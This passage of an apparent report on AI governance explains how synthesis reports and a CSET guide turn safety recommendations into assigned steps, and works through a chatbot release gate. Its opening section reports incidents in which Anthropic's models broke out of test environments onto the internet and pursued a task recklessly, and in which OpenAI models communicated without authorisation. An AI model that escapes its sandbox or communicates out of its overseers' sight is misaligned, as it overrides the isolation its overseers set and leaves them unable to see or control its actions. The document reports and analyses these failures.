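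Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked the company whether anyone had warned it of the risk, whether network logs existed, and who was responsible for reading them (Casar, 2026). He complained that Anthropic had not fully answered such questions in its reply to an earlier letter. He also pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged a different kind of failure. One of its internal teams had noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but no one who could act on it learned how significant it was.

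Some knowledge was missing at Anthropic too. Nobody knew that the connection was open, and only a check of that system at the time could have revealed it. The company also misjudged how its models would behave. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It also partly retracted its July statement that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. It had seen milder forms of both problems before, but its pre-release tests had never included a situation like this one. More research on the models might therefore have given some warning. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

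All of this comes from the company's own accounts, and a company might prefer to blame a faulty setting instead of its product. The later assessment is therefore more credible, because it places more of the blame on the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

Anthropic also didn't apply one of its own safeguards everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company began in May 2025 to release models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but left the filters off in chats with contractors until April 2026.

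### Is information the main shortage?

Several surveys in the review support this view, with practitioners naming lack of knowledge or training as their greatest difficulty. Most developers in Gao and colleagues' survey also saw gaps in their knowledge as an obstacle, and the misread toolkits are further evidence. If this view is right, better training and clearer documents should bring more techniques into use without changing who makes the decisions.

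The main argument for the other view, that authority and incentives are scarcer, is that the same complaint has persisted despite progress elsewhere. Since 2019, practitioners have become more aware of the problems, some have gained job titles that reflect this work, and many have acquired toolkits. But papers from the earliest to the latest still report that complaint, which is that companies don't give the work priority.

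The two shortages are hard to separate because each can cause the other. Training takes paid hours, so a company that gives the work low priority will also have untrained staff. Executives may give the work low priority because they don't understand what could go wrong, especially if their data scientists can't explain the results of a fairness test to them, a common finding in the review. The reasons reported also depend on whom researchers ask, and executives may be less likely than others to name their own priorities as the problem. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, the main difficulty they reported in putting published guidelines into practice was that the guidelines didn't match the stages of AI development.

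Complaints can also persist while organisations make a lot of progress. Suppose that information determines how many techniques get through the first three steps, finding, judging and translating them, while authority and incentives determine how many get through the last two, authorising them and keeping them up to date. If the success rate at each of the first three steps rises from 60% to 90% and the rate at each of the last two stays at 30%, the share of techniques in use rises from 1.9% to 6.6%. Use has more than tripled, but staff can still truthfully say that management rejects most of their proposals. Raising the last two rates to 60% as well would bring the share to 26%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why both sides could find support in the same company.

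In organisations that already employ security or responsible AI staff, a lack of authority and incentives seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of knowledge. The security staff knew the case for running models on their own servers, and many of the practitioners in the review could say what they would test if they had more time. The shop's developer, by contrast, can change the chatbot this afternoon without asking permission, but she doesn't know which change would stop the leak.

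Anthropic doesn't fit either view very well. It had the knowledge and the money, and it had shown that it was willing to stop work for security. But neither organisation seems to have had anyone whose job was to confirm that the connection was closed. A general course on AI safety or a bigger budget wouldn't have changed that.

Without settling the general question, a company can investigate its own case by listing the last ten safeguards its staff proposed and finding out what happened to each. If most stalled because nobody knew how to set them up, the company should pay for training or look for a better guide. If most are still waiting for a manager's approval, it should change who can approve them or what that manager's targets reward. A few may be missing because everyone thought somebody else had installed them, and the company should first name a person to check those.

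## How synthesis reports condense research and advice

A company whose safeguards stall for lack of know-how could ask someone to read all the published advice, but that would take weeks. Synthesis reports are meant to save everyone this reading. They differ in what they collect, though, so someone who picks the wrong one may learn a lot without getting closer to a decision.

### Findings, questions, measures and advice

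The *International AI Safety Report 2026* condenses research findings on AI's capabilities, risks and safeguards to inform policymakers. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the 2025 edition as the first comprehensive international synthesis of its kind, involving 30 nations and 100 experts.

The Singapore Consensus collects open research questions. Casper and Mindermann describe the 2026 edition as an "agenda-focused complement" to the *International AI Safety Report*, meant to attract investment in safety research. The 2026 edition came out of a meeting in May of that year, and its contributors, from 13 countries, include staff of frontier developers and government safety institutes. It groups research problems under risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and societal resilience (preparing society for failures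 and misuse). Resilience became a separate heading in this edition because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough.

Synthesis reports include the problems that people from rival companies and countries can agree on. Casper and Mindermann argue that safety research is often in everyone's interest, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. Problems that involve trade secrets may therefore get less space than they deserve.

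Practitioners will probably get more from the companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and being able to interrupt it, and describes technical practices for each. Some of these practices are well established, but those for groups of agents working together are still being researched.

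The MIT initiative's synthesis, the AI Risk Mitigation Database, is a catalogue of measures. In a later paper, also called *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) explain how they built it. *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, by Crichton and colleagues, merges the recommendations of many overlapping documents into a single harmonised framework.

| Synthesis | What it collects | Selection rule | Intended readers | What they can do next |
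|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Research findings | Experts judge which studies matter | Policymakers | Judge how serious a risk is and how far to trust current safeguards |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Research problems | Contributors agree that a problem is a priority | Funders, companies and governments | Decide which research to pay for or share |
| MIT's database | Measures that reduce risk | Every item in 13 documents that fits a definition | Managers, developers, regulators and auditors | Look up the options in a category |
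| CSET's framework | Recommendations to organisations | Recommendations from 52 guidance documents, merged where they overlap | Practitioners and policymakers | Compare the list with what an organisation already does |

The shop's developer would learn from the *International AI Safety Report* that filters are weaker against determined attackers, and from the Singapore Consensus that defences against prompt injection are still a research priority. MIT's "access management" category covers who may use an AI system and for what, not which records a chatbot may look up. CSET's framework would probably be the most relevant to the fault in her database, because it has topics on access control and on handling personal data.

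### From 52 documents to 258 recommendations

CSET's team began with 52 frameworks, voluntary standards and descriptions of best practice from organisations including international bodies, government agencies, standards-setting organisations, industry associations, think tanks and universities. The team counted 7,741 recommendations in these documents, then condensed them using what Crichton and colleagues call a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods.

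The process included clustering, which means sorting items into groups by how alike they are, without fixing the groups in advance. A common way to do this with text is to have a language model turn each recommendation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two such lists, a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The similarity is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. CSET calls its own process novel, so the details may differ.

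"Keep a list of the AI models in use" and "Maintain an inventory of AI systems" would score high for similarity although they share few words. But the opposite recommendations "Let developers read customers' messages" and "Do not let developers read customers' messages" may also score high, because they are about the same thing. This is a good reason to have people read each group before they merge it.

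The finished framework has 258 recommendations on 34 topics in five categories. Safety and security have ten topics each, governance has eight, detection and response has four, and privacy has two. The topics range from societal impact to locks and other physical security.

On average, each of the 258 recommendations replaces 30 of the originals. This slightly overstates the reduction, because one recommendation can contain several tasks. When CSET later split the 258 into single actions, it counted 814. Under IT.1, for example, an organisation should articulate its mission, develop a strategy, and align its IT initiatives and systems with its goals. IT.1 is also so general that it would apply to a company that has never used AI.

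### Three recommendations become one

Suppose three documents contain these (invented) recommendations:

- Test the chatbot for harmful answers before release.
- Before release, have people who did not build the chatbot test it for harmful answers.
- Test the chatbot for harmful answers before release and whenever the supplier changes the model.

An editor could merge them into "Test AI systems for harmful output before release." This is short and clear, and all three documents support it, but it leaves out the independent testers and the repeat test after a change of model. The repeat test may be what the shop's developer needs most, because she rents her model and the supplier can change it without her doing anything.

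The editor could instead keep every condition. The merged recommendation would then require independent testers before release and after every change of model, which is stricter than the recommendation in any of the three documents. A shop with one developer has no independent testers, so it could not comply. It might be better to keep the part common to all three documents and list the extra conditions below it with their sources. The framework would be longer, but readers could choose which conditions to apply.

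Synthesis reports are most likely to leave out conditions that few of their sources mention. If 29 out of 30 recommendations mention only testing before release, an editor looking for what they share will probably drop the one about supplier updates. But its writers may have mentioned updates because they had seen one go wrong.

When sources contradict each other, a synthesis report can merge their advice into something too vague to follow. Suppose one document recommends that companies keep chatbot conversations for a year so that staff can investigate incidents, and another recommends deleting them after 30 days to protect privacy. The merged version might be "Keep conversations for an appropriate period", which is consistent with both documents but doesn't tell companies how long that period should be.

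Crichton and colleagues describe a chain of references that links the steps in their 2026 guide to the framework, and the framework to the original documents. A reader could follow it back to look for conditions that were dropped along the way, but checking 30 originals for every recommendation would mean doing much of the work the framework was supposed to save.

CSET also developed methods for validating the framework and hopes others will reuse them. Validation could check whether every subject in the original documents still appears, or whether a reader can still recover the conditions attached to the original recommendations. A framework could cover every subject and still lose many of those conditions. To test for this, researchers could take a random sample of 200 original recommendations and have two people mark everything missing from the merged versions.

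### The claim about seven frameworks

In its best-known result, CSET reports that no existing document covers as much as the harmonised framework, and that an organisation would need more than 900 recommendations from seven or more frameworks to approximate its scope.

Any such number comes from adding existing frameworks together until they cover roughly the same ground, so it depends on what counts as "roughly". Suppose the broadest existing framework covers half of the harmonised one, and each further framework covers 30% of what is still missing. After n frameworks,

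share covered = 1 − 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

Three frameworks would then cover about 75% and seven about 94%, but it would take twelve to reach 99%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how a small change in required coverage could change "seven" to "three" or "twelve".

The 900 recommendations are a fairer baseline than the original 7,741, because no sensible organisation would read all 52 documents. At one minute per recommendation, 900 take 15 hours to read and the framework's 258 take a little over four. The framework therefore saves about 11 hours against this baseline, compared with 125 against the full collection. That is still a decent saving, especially for someone who would otherwise have to work out which seven frameworks to read.

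The claim also applies only to organisations that want everything in the framework. The CSET team merged 52 documents, so probably none of them is as broad as the result. An insurer with a large IT department may need most of the 34 topics, but the shop may need only five or six, which one or two existing documents might cover.

### What the AI score measures

CSET gives each recommendation an "AI score", which indicates how far its content comes from guidance written specifically for AI. In CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”*, the stated purpose is to show where new AI guidance overlaps with what organisations already do. The simplest version of such a score would be

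AI score = originals from AI-specific documents / all originals merged

A merged recommendation would score 80% if 24 of the 30 recommendations combined into it came from AI-specific documents. CSET derives its score from the harmonising process, but may use a different formula.

A company can use the score to divide up the work. If a recommendation has a low score, the security or privacy team may already be following it, so the first step is to ask them. If the score is high, the company will probably need a new procedure, and perhaps someone with new skills.

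A recommendation can score low and still be important for AI. The rule that a database should release an order only to the customer who placed it is much older than chatbots, so it would probably score low. But if the shop's chatbot is looking up other people's orders, that rule would stop the leak. The developer could easily miss it if she read only the high-scoring recommendations to save time.

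The score may also depend on which documents the researchers collected. With the simple formula, adding ten general security standards to the collection would lower the scores of many recommendations without changing their content.

### How MIT sorted 831 measures

Saeri and colleagues sorted measures into categories but didn't merge them. They started with documents they already knew, followed the references, looked for work by prominent authors and organisations, and screened the results informally. They chose 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, academic papers and a failed Californian bill. From these they extracted every mitigation, which they defined as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk.

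They built the first categories from four of the documents. They tried grouping measures in several ways, including by the risk addressed, by who carries them out and by stage of risk management. The grouping that fit the most measures combined the stage in an AI system's life with whether a measure changes the technology or people's behaviour. They then went through three rounds of revising the categories and testing them on a new document.

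The finished catalogue has four categories and 23 subcategories. Operational processes account for 295 measures, governance and oversight for 248, transparency and accountability for 171, and technical and security measures for 101. The remaining 16 didn't fit any category. They include "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into separate tasks.

The paper describes the 831 measures as distinct, but the counts for the 13 documents add up to exactly 831, so a measure that two documents recommend appears twice. The database therefore takes longer to read than a harmonised framework would. But because the team kept the original wording where it could, the database is more likely to keep conditions that might be lost if similar measures were merged.

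The team had planned to rely heavily on AI assistants. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the models they used in 2025 missed some measures, combined others and occasionally invented some that weren't in the documents, so people checked the extraction by hand. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion. Members of the initiative have worked with CSET researchers on a pilot that maps more than 950 governance documents. They began by comparing five language models with six human reviewers.

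A catalogue drawn from documents can only contain what their writers included. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, compared MIT's categories with 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. They used a language model to extract the actions people took in response, found such actions in 6,893 articles, and assigned 23,994 labels. About 40% of the labels (9,629) were for kinds of action missing from MIT's catalogue, so they added four categories: restricting or correcting a system, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance and denial.

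The reported 67% increase in coverage appears to be the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones. The number of subcategories rose by only 39%, from 23 to 32.

Part of the mismatch comes from the sources. News reports cover fines and lawsuits but not filters that work. The documents in MIT's collection mostly advise organisations that develop or deploy the most capable systems and, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, pay less attention to regulators and users. Denial also doesn't fit MIT's definition of a mitigation, since a company that denies a problem has not reduced it. The study is still a useful reminder that switching off or restricting a system is a common response, and that a company would do well to decide in advance who may order it. Despite the study's title, a count of responses can't show which ones worked.

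### Agreement, copying and effect

When a report condenses thousands of recommendations, some recur. CSET suggests that practitioners use its framework to prioritise the practices "most salient across existing guidance documents". This is a sensible way to find out what most writers recommend, but it provides little evidence of what works.

How much repetition should count as evidence depends on how the writers arrived at their recommendations. Suppose an expert body recommends a measure that works with probability w, and one that doesn't work with probability v. If k bodies judge the measure independently and all recommend it, then

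odds that it works = earlier odds × (w/v)ᵏ

Suppose a body recommends a measure with probability w = 0.8 if it works and v = 0.4 if it doesn't, and the measure has a 50% chance of working before anyone recommends it. One recommendation raises that probability to 67%, and five independent ones raise it to 97%. If four of the five bodies copied the first, the probability stays at 67%. If all of them recommend whatever sounds sensible, whether it works or not, then w equals v and even 50 recommendations leave the probability at 50%.

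The documents in MIT's collection are not independent of one another. Two are themselves syntheses, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and the Unified Control Framework. Two more, which together contain 283 of the 831 measures, are profiles that adapt or follow the same risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their writers may have had good reasons to agree with that framework, but agreement between the two profiles shouldn't count as two separate findings.

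Long documents also distort the count. Two of the 13 documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 measures, or 45% of the total, while the Californian bill supplied ten. Splitting a task into six items adds six entries to the database, while describing the same task in one sentence adds only one. Data governance has 57 measures and whistleblower protection has ten, but they would rank equally by number of documents because each appears in seven.

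Saeri and colleagues warn that how often documents mention a measure doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or how widely organisations use it. They also didn't assess whether the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another. Only nine of the 831 measures are about model alignment, which the MIT initiative considers fundamentally important for preventing catastrophes. Alignment may be rare in these documents because few organisations train their own models or because the writers neglected it, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

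Crichton and colleagues explain in the 2026 guide that the citations beside their implementation steps are resources for carrying out a step, not evidence for it. A practitioner who sees six references next to a step could easily mistake them for six studies showing that it works. An evidence grade beside each recommendation would prevent this, but someone would have to review the studies first.

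### Why shared wording is still worth having

A harmonised framework can be useful even if repetition doesn't prove that a practice works, because organisations spend a lot of time working out what different documents require. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analysed more than 500 AI standards and describes "decision paralysis" in organisations that face competing and overlapping ones. The overlap may be a bigger problem than the number of standards. Laptop manufacturers also deal with many standards, and Schiff cites a count of more than 250 technical standards involved in a single laptop. But a standard for a laptop's wireless signal has little to do with one for its charger, whereas two AI frameworks may both require a risk assessment in slightly different words.

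Schiff recommends crosswalks, which are tables showing which items in one framework correspond to items in another. A common framework makes these much cheaper. To link each of n documents directly to every other, somebody needs

n × (n − 1) / 2

crosswalks, which is 1,326 for 52 documents. If each document links only to a common framework, 52 are enough. A company that has tested its chatbot could then file the results once and use them for a customer, an auditor and a regulator who follow different documents. It would still have to check for conditions that the common wording leaves out, such as a requirement for independent testers.

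A common vocabulary could also help people who write rules and contracts. Saeri and colleagues suggest that regulators use their categories to turn a general duty, such as implementing "appropriate risk controls", into measurable criteria. An insurer buying an assistant to handle claims could do the same. Repetition is useful here because customers and auditors are likely to ask about a practice that appears in many documents, whether or not it works.

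These savings depend on people meaning the same thing by the same words. All 13 documents in MIT's collection mention risk management, but they define it differently or not at all. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier expert survey in which 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice. The MIT initiative warns that an organisation could claim to be managing risk by doing almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk. Schiff similarly worries about superficial compliance, where organisations tick boxes without changing much.

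A harmonised framework is one more document to find, so it reduces the clutter only if people use it instead of some of the older ones, or at least as an index to them.

Schiff suggests that organisations with few staff choose a good enough framework and adopt it in layers as capacity grows. The shop's developer could start with CSET's topics on access control and personal data, and leave most of the other 32 until the shop has someone to work on them.

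## How a guide turns a recommendation into assigned steps

A company with a harmonised framework still has to turn each recommendation into tasks that a manager can assign and check. In their April 2026 guide, *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton and colleagues tried to do much of this work in advance. The guide has about 85 pages before the reference list, most of them tables of steps.

### Six answers for every step

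Each step comes with answers to six questions. The table shows them for a step called "Release Criteria".

| Question | Kind of answer | Answer for "Release Criteria" |
|---|---|---|
| What? | A step, with a few detailed recommendations | Set conditions that the model and system must meet before approval |
| When? | One of 19 stages in the adoption of AI | Define, an early planning stage |
| Where? | One of seven levels in the organisation | Model |
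| Who? | One or more functional teams | Innovation, which covers research and development |
| How? | Links to outside resources | Five documents |
| Why? | Codes of recommendations in the harmonised framework | IT.7 and TO.2 |

Crichton and colleagues think frameworks that leave out roles serve their readers poorly, but they name teams rather than assign steps to individual positions because organisations differ too much.

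The answer to "why" is the least satisfying. The tables contain only the codes, so a reader has to open the framework to see the wording of IT.7, and even then learns only where the advice came from.

### From two sentences to four teams

To find the steps, Crichton and colleagues broke each of the framework's 258 recommendations into pairs, each made up of an action and a subject. Their example is IT.1, the two-sentence recommendation on mission, strategy and IT, which yields four pairs: "articulate mission", "develop strategy", "align IT initiatives" and "align systems".

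The whole framework produced 814 pairs, about three per recommendation. Many overlapped, so the team used its judgement to group similar ones into 232 implementation steps.

In the finished guide, the code IT.1 appears beside four steps. Leadership writes the mission statement and sets objectives. Strategy and Innovation look for problems that AI could help with. Strategy and Leadership write the AI strategy, and Operations brings everyday practice into line with it. Naming the teams responsible for each step makes IT.1 harder to ignore than it is in the framework, where a chief executive could easily agree with it and do nothing.

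Splitting recommendations this way can lose detail, because each pair contains only a verb and its object. "Before release, have people who did not build the chatbot test it for harmful answers" would become "test chatbot". The stage restores the timing, but the requirement for independent testers is lost unless somebody adds it back. The guide does this in a separate step on independent validation, which includes outside auditors.

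Some steps are also easier for a manager to check than others. For "Set release criteria", the manager only has to see whether the list exists. "Understand that AI evaluations have limits", from the later approval stage, is sensible advice but harder to check because it isn't a task.

The guide is slightly inconsistent about how many steps it contains. The chapter on method gives 232, while the conclusion gives 238, along with 817 detailed recommendations and 1,225 resources. Counting the entries in the overview table gives 235. The difference hardly matters to someone looking up one task, but an auditor certifying that a company had completed every step would need a definite list.

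### Nineteen stages and seven levels

The 19 stages belong to five phases: review, planning, implementation, deployment and operation. An organisation starts by assessing itself and ends by improving its practices, which leads back to another self-assessment. The order is loose, since monitoring never stops and approval should happen more than once. Crichton and colleagues want at least one approval between planning and implementation, in addition to the main one before deployment.

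The levels run from the whole organisation down to the product that people use. The step counts in the table come from the entries in the guide's overview.

| Level | What it covers | Executive usually responsible | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Strategy, structure and surroundings | Chief executive | 32 |
| Operations | Procedures, contingency plans, outside relationships | Chief operating officer | 38 |
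| Workforce | Hiring, training and oversight of staff | Chief human resources officer | 22 |
| Infrastructure | Networks, architecture and IT services | Chief information officer | 38 |
| Data | Collecting, processing and managing data | Chief data officer or chief information officer | 27 |
| Model | Training and testing the model | Chief technology officer or chief AI officer | 41 |
| System | The software around the model, and its users | Chief product officer | 37 |

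Data comes above the model because one dataset may train several models, and the model comes above the system because several products may use the same model. Only 78 of the 235 steps, about a third, are at the model or system level. The rest cover things such as contracts, backups, staff training and door locks.

Nineteen stages and seven levels make a grid of 133 cells, and every cell contains at least one step. The advice is unlikely to have fit the grid so neatly without adjustment, so the layout may have shaped some of the content. For example, two of the three recommendations in the model-level step of the Deploy stage mainly refer the reader back to earlier steps.

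Readers can search the guide in four ways. A board member might go through it by stage, while a human resources manager might read only the workforce level. A finance officer can search for her team's name. A compliance officer who already uses the harmonised framework can search for a code such as IT.7.

### A chatbot at the release gate

Suppose a broadband company with 400 employees wants a chatbot to explain bills and help with faults. It rents the model from a frontier developer and expects 50,000 conversations a month.

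Its managers want a release gate, which is a point in development that a system may pass only when stated conditions are met. "Release Criteria" is the obvious place to start. The company has no department called Innovation, so its software developers take on the step. They find three recommendations:

- set criteria that the model and system must meet before approval;
- identify what should influence the decision to deploy the technology, or to develop it at all;
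- set risk thresholds for the model's performance and capabilities, to govern both the release and the response to later problems.

The first recommendation links to a 2007 text by Johanna Rothman on using release criteria to check whether software is finished. The text long predates today's chatbots, as does the problem of deciding when software is ready. The second links to "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy", a 2020 conference paper by Solon Barocas and others. Its title alone is a useful reminder that the company could decide not to have a chatbot.

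The third recommendation, on thresholds, links to three 2025 publications from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group of frontier developers), the AI Governance Initiative in Oxford, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley. Their titles refer to frontier AI, advanced AI systems and intolerable risk. The broadband company is mostly worried about its chatbot misquoting a bill, so it will probably have to work out its own threshold.

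The developers can still write a one-page list of conditions on the same day, while the project is in planning and before there are any test results. A team that waits for the results may be tempted to choose conditions that its chatbot already meets.

The list then has to reach the people who approve the launch. The guide divides this work among several later steps and leaves the decisions in the last column of the table to the company.

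| Step in the guide | Team | What the company does | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define: Requirements | Leadership, Legal | States how much risk it accepts | How many customers may get a wrong answer |
| Define: Metrics | Innovation, Product | Chooses what to measure | What counts as wrong, and who judges |
| Define: Release Criteria | Innovation | Writes the conditions | The thresholds |
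| Plan: Release; Plan: Deployment | Innovation, with Product for deployment | Plans a launch in stages | How many customers get the chatbot first |
| Approve: Release Criteria | Product | Compares test results with the conditions | Whether a near miss is a pass |
| Approve: Risk Threshold | Risk | Compares test results with the accepted risk | What happens if Risk and Product disagree |
| Approve: Go/No-Go Decision | Leadership | Decides whether to launch | Which conditions it may waive |
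| Deploy: Release; Deploy: Deployment | Product, Infrastructure | Checks the conditions again and launches | Which results would end the launch |

These ten steps contain 42 links. Reading all of them at half an hour each would take 21 hours, not counting the steps on testing.

The thread is also easier to follow backwards than forwards. The later steps refer to "Define Release Criteria", but that step, in the Define stage, doesn't refer to them. Searching by code doesn't solve this, because a compliance officer who searches for IT.7 finds five steps but misses the check in the Approve stage, which has the codes IT.8 and DD.10. Searching for the words "Release Criteria" works better.

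Innovation writes the conditions and Product checks them. This is better than having one team do both, but Product often has the most to gain from launching on time. The company could let Risk block the launch, with only the chief executive able to overrule it. The guide leaves such decisions about authority to each organisation.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is the hardest part of the list to write. One way to set it is to start with the harm that the company is prepared to accept:

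highest acceptable error rate = harmful errors the company accepts per month / (conversations per month × share of errors that do harm)

Suppose the support staff can correct 250 wrong bill explanations a month. If the company treats every wrong explanation as harmful, the threshold is 250 / 50,000, or 0.5%. If it counts only the errors that customers complain about, and they complain about half of them, the threshold rises to 1%. A chatbot that is wrong 0.8% of the time would fail under the first rule but pass under the second. Which rule is right depends on what the company thinks it owes customers who don't notice they have been misinformed, so the company can't settle the question with more technical reading.

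The company also has to decide how many conversations to test. It could run 200 and allow one error, or run 1,000 and allow five. Both rules allow an error rate of 0.5%, but a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would pass the short test about 40% of the time and the long one only about 7% of the time. However, a chatbot exactly at the limit would fail the long test 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the short one. At two minutes per conversation, checking the long test would also take 33 hours instead of seven.

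A percentage is the wrong kind of condition for some harms. If 0.5% of conversations revealed another customer's account, the company would have 250 leaks a month. A better condition is that the chatbot can look up only the logged-in customer's account. The guide's access control step includes limits on what information an AI system can take in, and Cybersecurity could check that such a limit works.

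The company should also decide in advance what happens if the chatbot fails. Crichton and colleagues suggest considering "if-then" commitments for this. For example, if more than 0.5% of billing answers are wrong, then the chatbot launches for fault reports only. It is easier to agree to this in March than two days before a June launch.

Because the company rents its model, the supplier could change it after the launch. Crichton and colleagues recommend regular testing after deployment, and testing all updates in an isolated environment first. But the company may not be able to hold back an update to a model that runs on somebody else's computers. It has to decide whether the chatbot must pass the release gate again when the model changes, and it should try to negotiate a contract clause that requires advance notice. The guide's step on contracts mentions privacy, security, intellectual property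 and liability, so the company would have to add this clause itself.

### The missing lawyers and other problems of ownership

The guide's table of functional teams has 19 entries, each with a leading executive and a short description of the team's role. Legal isn't in the table, although the guide names it as an owner of 11 steps and the only owner of three of them. The 11 steps include contracts, the lawful basis for using personal data, and redress for people harmed in an incident. Every other team named as an owner is in the table.

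The omission is odd because the instructions for searching by team refer readers to the names in this table, and their first example of such a reader is a legal professional. She would still find her steps by searching for "Legal". The bigger risk is that a manager uses the table to decide whom to invite to the project. At the broadband company, the lawyers would then miss the meeting where Leadership decides how much risk to accept.

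Searching for a team's name works better for some teams than for others. A search for "Finance" quickly finds three steps. The risk team owns four, but "risk" also appears throughout the guide in its ordinary sense, so a risk manager would do better to use the overview table.

Many steps have more than one owner. Cybersecurity, Privacy, Trust & Safety, and Operations share the job of defining what counts as an incident, and the guide doesn't name a lead. The column is headed "Owner", but Crichton and colleagues describe the listed teams only as those likely to be involved. If each team expects another to begin, none will. Anthropic and its testing partner had a similar problem when neither noticed that a test environment was connected to the internet. A company can avoid this by naming one person for each step, and the guide has a separate step for recording who owns what.

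Some of the assignments look doubtful. Workforce, the human resources department, is responsible for independently validating the system and its test results, probably because the step sits at the workforce level of the grid. Most companies would be better off giving this validation to Risk or Compliance.

### Everything has the same weight

Crichton and colleagues list 235 steps without ranking them by importance. The list includes both release criteria and federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays in several places. The broadband company doesn't train its model, so it can ignore federated learning. But the list could still be long after a company removes the steps that don't apply. At one step a week, a company would need four and a half years to complete all 235, and a year and a half even if only a third applied.

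The guide does contain some hints about priorities. Recommendations that begin with "consider" are presumably more optional than those that begin with "ensure". Crichton and colleagues also advise less mature organisations to start with simpler applications and rely on outside suppliers before they build advanced models. The order of the stages shows what to do first, which isn't the same as what matters most. A company that worked through the guide in order and ran out of money halfway would have a mission statement and a plan for responding to incidents, but would not have reached the step on testing that plan.

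Ranking the steps by importance would have been hard to defend, because the most urgent step for a hospital may be irrelevant to a games studio, and there is little evidence about how much each step helps. A short list of steps that nearly everyone should take would be easier to justify.

### Where the links lead

The links are there to help with a step, not to prove that it works, so it is fair to judge them by their usefulness. They vary widely, and lead to technical standards, advice from government cybersecurity agencies, academic papers, magazine articles and company blogs. In the steps on the chatbot's release, a link about go/no-go decisions leads to a 1984 article. The links about launching in stages lead to blog posts by Harness and Ivanti, which both sell software.

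A vendor's blog post may be the quickest explanation of a canary deployment, in which a small share of users get a new version first. A developer with an hour to spare could reasonably prefer it to a journal article. But a vendor has an interest in making its own kind of product look necessary. The tables show links only as numbers, so readers have to check the reference list to find out what kind of source each one is. A label such as "vendor", "ten-minute read" or "for developers" would have helped them choose.

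Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that the guide is a snapshot, since its collection ends in late 2025. They expect detailed advice to change quickly, while established principles for managing software will continue to apply. The steps on release criteria include examples of both, as Rothman's text has lasted almost two decades, but thresholds for the most advanced models may need revision whenever those models improve. The guide also came out too early to draw on the break-ins during security tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

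The advice is meant for any sector and any use of AI, with an emphasis on generative AI. Crichton and colleagues tell readers to treat it as a baseline, find out where it falls short for their own case, and look for more specific guidance. The broadband company would soon find a gap. A customer whose line has failed may be unable to phone for help, so the chatbot needs to recognise an emergency and pass the customer to a person. A bookshop may never need this, but a broadband company should make it a condition of release.

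### The same decision in other guides

Crichton and colleagues acknowledge three earlier efforts to connect principles with practice: the playbook for the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), several guides from the software security foundation OWASP, and a governance toolkit that the Partnership on AI produced with Microsoft.

For the broadband company, some of these organisations' work supplements the CSET guide more than it competes with it. The security testing step links to OWASP's guide to testing AI, and the step on inputs links to OWASP's pages on prompt injection. The cybersecurity team could use these to design the attacks that the chatbot has to withstand before launch. The release step links to the Partnership on AI's material on model deployment, to help decide how much transparency and care a release needs. The CSET guide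 is therefore partly an index to more specialised guides, and someone who already knows that the problem is prompt injection could go directly to OWASP.

The NIST framework divides the release decision into two outcomes. Under Map 1.5, the organisation has determined and documented how much risk it tolerates. Under Manage 1.1, somebody has determined whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. Both goals are clear, but the framework doesn't assign either one to a team. The CSET guide assigns the work for these outcomes to Leadership, Legal, Innovation, Product and Risk.

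*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the NIST framework for companies that train large models. It sets nine groups of steps as the minimum for every user, and the rest of the document is for those who want to go further. One of the nine is to set thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks. Another is to check all the high-priority steps at each major go/no-go decision, including decisions about large investments in development. A developer following this advice could stop a project before spending most of the money.

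Barrett and colleagues also quote NIST's advice that when risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. This is firmer than the CSET guide's go/no-go step, which recommends processes that let decision-makers change or abandon their plans. Elsewhere, Crichton and colleagues advise against pursuing AI if the risks are too great.

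The CSET guide mostly assigns work to teams within one organisation. Barrett and colleagues divide it between organisations, which may be the most useful idea for the broadband company. Each organisation should take on the risk assessments for which it has enough information and ability, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. The frontier developer would test whether the model can help with cyberattacks, and the broadband company would test whether the chatbot describes the company's tariffs correctly. The company could then ask for the developer's results instead of trying to reproduce them.

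None of these formulations includes a maximum error rate that the company could copy for its answers about bills. This is unsurprising, since an error rate that is tolerable for broadband bills would be far too high for doses of medicine.

### Which readers the design suits

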